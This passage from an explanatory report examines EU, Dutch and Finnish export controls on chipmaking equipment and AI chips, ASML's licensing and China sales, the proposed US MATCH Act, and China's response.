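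On a broad reading, that is enough, because Article 17(1) concerns what member states have accepted, and nothing prevents them from accepting more within Wassenaar than its other members do. All 27 governments agreed, so none lost its say. Parliament and the Council could also have objected to the new list, but neither stopped it.

On a narrow reading, a state accepts a commitment as a member of Wassenaar only when Wassenaar itself adopts the item by consensus. In May 2025, on this reading, the EU states only made an agreement among themselves, and one of them, Cyprus, was not a Wassenaar member. Parliament and the Council would therefore have to amend the Regulation to add these items, or each state would have to use Article 9. An argument for this reading is that if an agreement among member states were enough, they could commit themselves to controlling anything, and the link to the international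 groups would hardly limit the Commission.

The official *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the changes to decisions and commitments within the export control groups, and refers readers to Wassenaar's list of December 2024. That list cannot be the source of items on which Wassenaar failed to agree, so the summary does not settle where those items came from. In a post on EMSNow, *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, the law firm Pillsbury calls the 500 series "EU-only controls". This fairly describes how the entries came about, although the post also mentions British plans for similar controls.

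The narrow reading seems closer to the wording, but a government is unlikely to go to court over a list it supported. An exporter whose licence application fails might argue in a national court that the entry is invalid, and that court could ask the EU's Court of Justice to decide. If the exporter won, the Netherlands would have no list-based control on quantum computers until the minister issued a new order, because it has repealed the old one.

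A change to Article 17 could remove the doubt, and the early evaluation that the Commission proposed in the White Paper could lead to one. In June 2026 the Commission reported that it had been "actively moving forward" on all the White Paper's main proposals. The report included no findings from the evaluation and no date for completing it.

### What stayed on national lists

Finland kept its controls on high-performance chips, including graphics processors (GPUs), on computers that contain them, and on the related technology. A chip falls under the Finnish entry if it can move at least 600 gigabytes of data a second in and out, not counting traffic with volatile memory, and has a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more. The formula is:

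Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The Finnish act gives the example of a chip with two processors that each perform 200 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Its score is 2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400, which is over the limit. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020 widely used for AI, scores 4,992, which is under the limit. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, scores about 15,800.

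The Dutch and Finnish governments disagree about what happened to this control. The second Dutch order had an entry nearly identical to Finland's. The Dutch ministry stated that everything in the order had moved to Annex I, with the chips now under 3A501.a.16, but Finland told the Commission that its own entry remained in force. Lester also describes GPUs as part of Finland's contribution to the July 2026 compilation.

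The new EU entry may cover fewer chips than the national ones did. ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* illustrates it with field-programmable logic devices, which customers can reconfigure after purchase, and not with GPUs. If the entry is narrower, the Netherlands dropped its licence requirement for some chips, perhaps unintentionally, when it repealed the order. Otherwise, Finland is keeping a control it no longer needs.

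Spain's position is also unclear. The information note of May 2026 lists four Spanish entries: ammonium nitrate suitable for explosives, radio equipment for taking over or jamming drones, systems for intercepting communications, and software for those systems. But Lester reports that Spain's list in the July compilation also includes quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, and 3D printers for explosives and propellants ("energetic materials").

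Spain may simply not have removed entries that Annex I has replaced. The information note also still lists Germany's quantum entry. Such outdated entries have little legal effect, but Spain's entry on 3D printers is probably an exception, because the Dutch entry that became the EU control on 3D printers covers only machines that make metal parts.

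## Licensing, American pressure and sales to China

A listed machine can still go to China if the Dutch trade minister grants a licence. ASML has also needed American permission for some machines. The US Congress is considering a law that would apply American limits to Dutch machines even if the minister disagreed.

### One application, from exporter to minister

Under the order in the Staatscourant, if ASML wants to ship an NXT:1980i to a chip factory in China, it must send a licence application to the head of Dutch customs. The application must give the names and addresses of the exporter, the recipient and the end user, and the machine's final destination. Customs can also ask for the sales contract, technical specifications and a statement about how the buyer will use the machine.

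Customs receives the application, but the minister grants the licence. The order lists no forbidden countries and sets no deadline for a decision. When the ministry extended the order in 2024, the Government of the Netherlands stressed that it would assess applications case by case and that the measure was not an export ban.

The minister can attach conditions to a licence or limit its scope. According to the explanatory note, the minister will do this mainly when officials want extra assurance that the machine will reach the stated destination and that the buyer will use it as declared. A condition might forbid the buyer from moving the machine to another factory.

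The minister can also withdraw a licence if the exporter supplied wrong or incomplete information, if someone breached its conditions, or for reasons of Dutch foreign and security policy. The third ground lets the government reverse its approval of a sale even when the exporter and the buyer have done nothing wrong.

That probably happened around the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had partially revoked a licence for shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, which affected a small number of customers in China. ASML expected no material effect on its 2023 results and did not say which ground the government had used. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked ASML to cancel some of the shipments, which also suggests that the government used the policy ground.

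Outsiders can learn little about other decisions. The Dutch government publishes figures on dual-use exports, but Reuters reported in January 2025 that it had left out most of ASML's sales. Secrecy has a commercial reason, because so few companies make this equipment that a total for lithography exports to China would practically reveal ASML's order book. But without the numbers of licences granted and refused, neither parliament nor the public can judge how strict the case-by-case assessment is. ASML's sales figures are a poor substitute because they don't show refusals or sales that the company never tried to make.

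### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American export rules can apply to goods that never enter the United States. A foreign-made product bound for China normally falls under them if controlled American components make up more than 25% of its value. The "foreign direct product rule" can cover a product made with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them. The export rules also apply to American citizens and residents abroad, and in October 2022 ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

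ASML is exposed to these rules because it buys American parts and makes some of its own in the United States. The light sources for its DUV machines, for example, come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

In October 2023 the United States lowered the 25% threshold to zero for one group of immersion machines bound for factories that make advanced chips. Any controlled American part in such a machine was now enough to require an American licence. The group included the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which were not yet on the Dutch list.

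The American rule exempted machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list. When the Netherlands listed these two models in September 2024, ASML could apply to The Hague for licences instead of Washington. The Dutch announcement did not mention this and presented the change as a security decision. Both explanations may be true, but the exemption gave the Dutch government a strong reason to act, because it could decide on these sales itself only if it controlled the machines.

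The United States made a similar concession in December 2024, when it extended its rules to more foreign-made chipmaking tools but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries.

All this rests on an understanding that American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached in Washington in late January 2023. Schreinemacher's letter to parliament followed in March, and Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July. Because the three governments never published a text, it is unclear whether the Dutch government promised only to require licences for certain machines or also to refuse them for certain buyers. American complaints about allied controls now concern both which machines need licences and which buyers are refused them.

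### Sales to China rose after the controls began

ASML reports each region's share of its income from machine sales. The euro amounts below are calculated from those shares and are approximate.

| Year | China's share of machine sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €8.1 billion |

ASML expects about 20% of its total 2026 sales, including servicing, to come from China, as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

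Some of the increase was early buying. China's share rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the Dutch order took effect. ASML could still ship its newer immersion machines to China until the end of that year, so customers had good reason to take delivery quickly.

But the share was even higher after that period ended, at 49% in each of the first two quarters of 2024. Customers may have been stocking up on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i before those also became harder to get. ASML said it had a backlog because it had previously filled less than half of its Chinese orders, and that it caught up when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries. Many of the machines were also for older kinds of chips, which China was building factories to make anyway.

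ASML estimated in early 2024 that export controls would affect 10 to 15% of its China sales that year. Its sales of machines to China then grew by roughly 40%. ASML may well have lost some orders because of the controls, but ordinary demand and the backlog were much larger.

China's share of ASML's sales may have fallen in 2026 mostly because sales elsewhere grew, so the fall is not clear evidence of an effect either. ASML's total sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, driven by demand for AI chips. If China accounted for 20% of that, sales there were about €2.3 billion, compared with an average of about €2 billion a quarter from machines alone in 2025. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, described Chinese demand as still strong and expected new factories to support it in 2027 and beyond, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China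 counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking?

Chinese companies still make advanced chips less efficiently than the leading factories in Taiwan and South Korea. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The process SMIC used was better than its earlier 7 nm process but still well behind the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020. Production also seems limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

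It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to the Dutch order. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and the Netherlands was already blocking those sales in 2019, four years before the order. Without EUV, a chipmaker needs more exposures per layer, which takes longer and produces more faulty chips. This alone could explain much of the gap. The order added a block on the best immersion machines, but Chinese factories had bought many of these before losing access.

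Chinese companies also appear to be working around the limits. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that some factories were upgrading older ASML machines with parts from the second-hand market. In the same month Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project considered 2030 a realistic date for that.

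ASML's executives have made claims that seem hard to reconcile. In Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), a report on the company's third-quarter results, Fouquet said Chinese lithography makers were not a threat because they had made little progress and lacked drive. The same week, finance chief Roger Dassen warned that tighter American limits would speed up Chinese development.

Both could be right. A Chinese factory that can buy a proven ASML machine has little reason to risk its production on a local one, but it has more reason to do so if it can no longer buy from ASML. ASML also has an interest in both claims, because the first reassures investors and the second discourages lawmakers. The evidence so far fits a delay of some years, with EUV as the main cause. It does not show whether stricter limits on older machines would lengthen or shorten the delay.

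### What the MATCH Act would do

A bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties followed with their own version. The House text, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), combines limits on machines with limits on customers.

The limits on machines would apply throughout China and a few other countries, including Russia and Iran. They would cover every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", as well as certain deposition and etching tools. The American limits would therefore cover the NXT:1965Ci, which the Dutch order appears to leave out. The only exception is for existing factories owned by companies from outside the countries concerned.

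The bill's limits on customers go further. They would cover factories that make advanced chips and any factory with present or past ties to certain companies, mainly SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The bill would block these factories from buying nearly anything with American content or technology, even if that content is a single chip. ASML probably could not sell them dry lithography machines either, although the Dutch order has never covered those.

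The bill also covers servicing at these factories, which it defines to include repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Some of this work already needs a Dutch licence because it involves controlled parts, software or technology. But that requirement applies only to listed machines, and the minister can grant the licence.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt the same controls or ones with the same practical effect. If the Netherlands did not, American agencies would have to apply the controls to Dutch equipment, either directly or by restricting what ASML may do with essential American components. The agencies could lift these controls once the Netherlands had adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them if the Netherlands later weakened its controls.

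The bill's text has changed since April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). A replacement text for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gave allies more time. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) gives the most recent account of the negotiations.

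| | Bill of 2 April | Replacement text, April | Version reported on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | not reported |
| Servicing at restricted factories | American licence, which agencies would refuse | American licence | American permission |

*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the resulting controls as almost impossible to change, but both April texts would expire after five years.

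Supporters want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for that package on 3 December 2026. According to Faisal, Scott's approval was the last one the sponsors needed to include the MATCH Act. Congress had not voted on the package by 4 December.

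### The sponsors' case and the Dutch reply

The sponsors argue that American controls achieve little if China can buy similar tools from allies. *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an endorsement from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, calls this the "allied gap". There is some evidence for this gap. In October 2025 a House committee reported that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five largest makers, 66% more than in 2022, and that these purchases were largely legal.

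They also worry that machines will be moved after delivery. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains that a company can buy equipment for a factory that makes older chips and later use it in a more advanced one. Any licence that depends on a declared end use has this weakness. The Dutch minister can forbid such a move, but Dutch officials would have trouble detecting it inside China, and the main sanction would be to refuse parts and future sales.

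The bill also has a commercial aim. American toolmakers lose sales when their government is stricter than others, and the sponsors want a "level playing field". The replacement text would forbid extensions that harm American companies' technological lead over companies in allied countries. Dutch ministers could reasonably ask how much of the bill is about security, and critics could ask the same about the Dutch aim of technological leadership in 2023.

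The Dutch government objects both to the limits and to the way the United States would impose them. On 18 November 2026 the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", arguing that each country should set its own export rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Eight days later the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

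A negotiated agreement would remove the objection to extraterritorial reach, but not the objection to the limits themselves. The minister could add the older immersion machines to the Dutch list by order. Refusing licences automatically would be harder, because the government has promised to look at each case and national measures must be proportionate.

Sjoerdsma is working with the European Commission because he expects the bill to affect the whole EU. The replacement text mentions optics and lasers as components that agencies might restrict. German companies supply ASML with both, so Germany could face the same deadline.

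Despite the dispute, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI, in June 2026. Sjoerdsma was in Washington that month to lobby against the bill and seemed "mainly irritated" after talks with his American counterpart, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in December.

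### China's response

China has objected to the Dutch controls from the start, but has mostly blamed the United States for them. After the partial withdrawal of ASML's licence became public in January 2024, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of bullying and urged the Netherlands to respect contracts. When the Netherlands expanded its control list that September, China's commerce ministry said it was dissatisfied and again accused the United States of coercing its allies.

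On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch order appeared, China announced export controls of its own, requiring licences for gallium and germanium. Chipmakers use both metals, and China is the main producer. Chinese officials said the measure was not aimed at any particular country, but many observers saw it as a response to the American, Japanese and Dutch controls.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing condemned the plan to add the MATCH Act and two other chip measures to the American defence bill. If the bill passes, ASML could also face claims in China. A 2021 Chinese law lets companies there sue a business that harms them by carrying out another country's discriminatory measures, and a customer whose machines ASML stopped repairing might try to sue.
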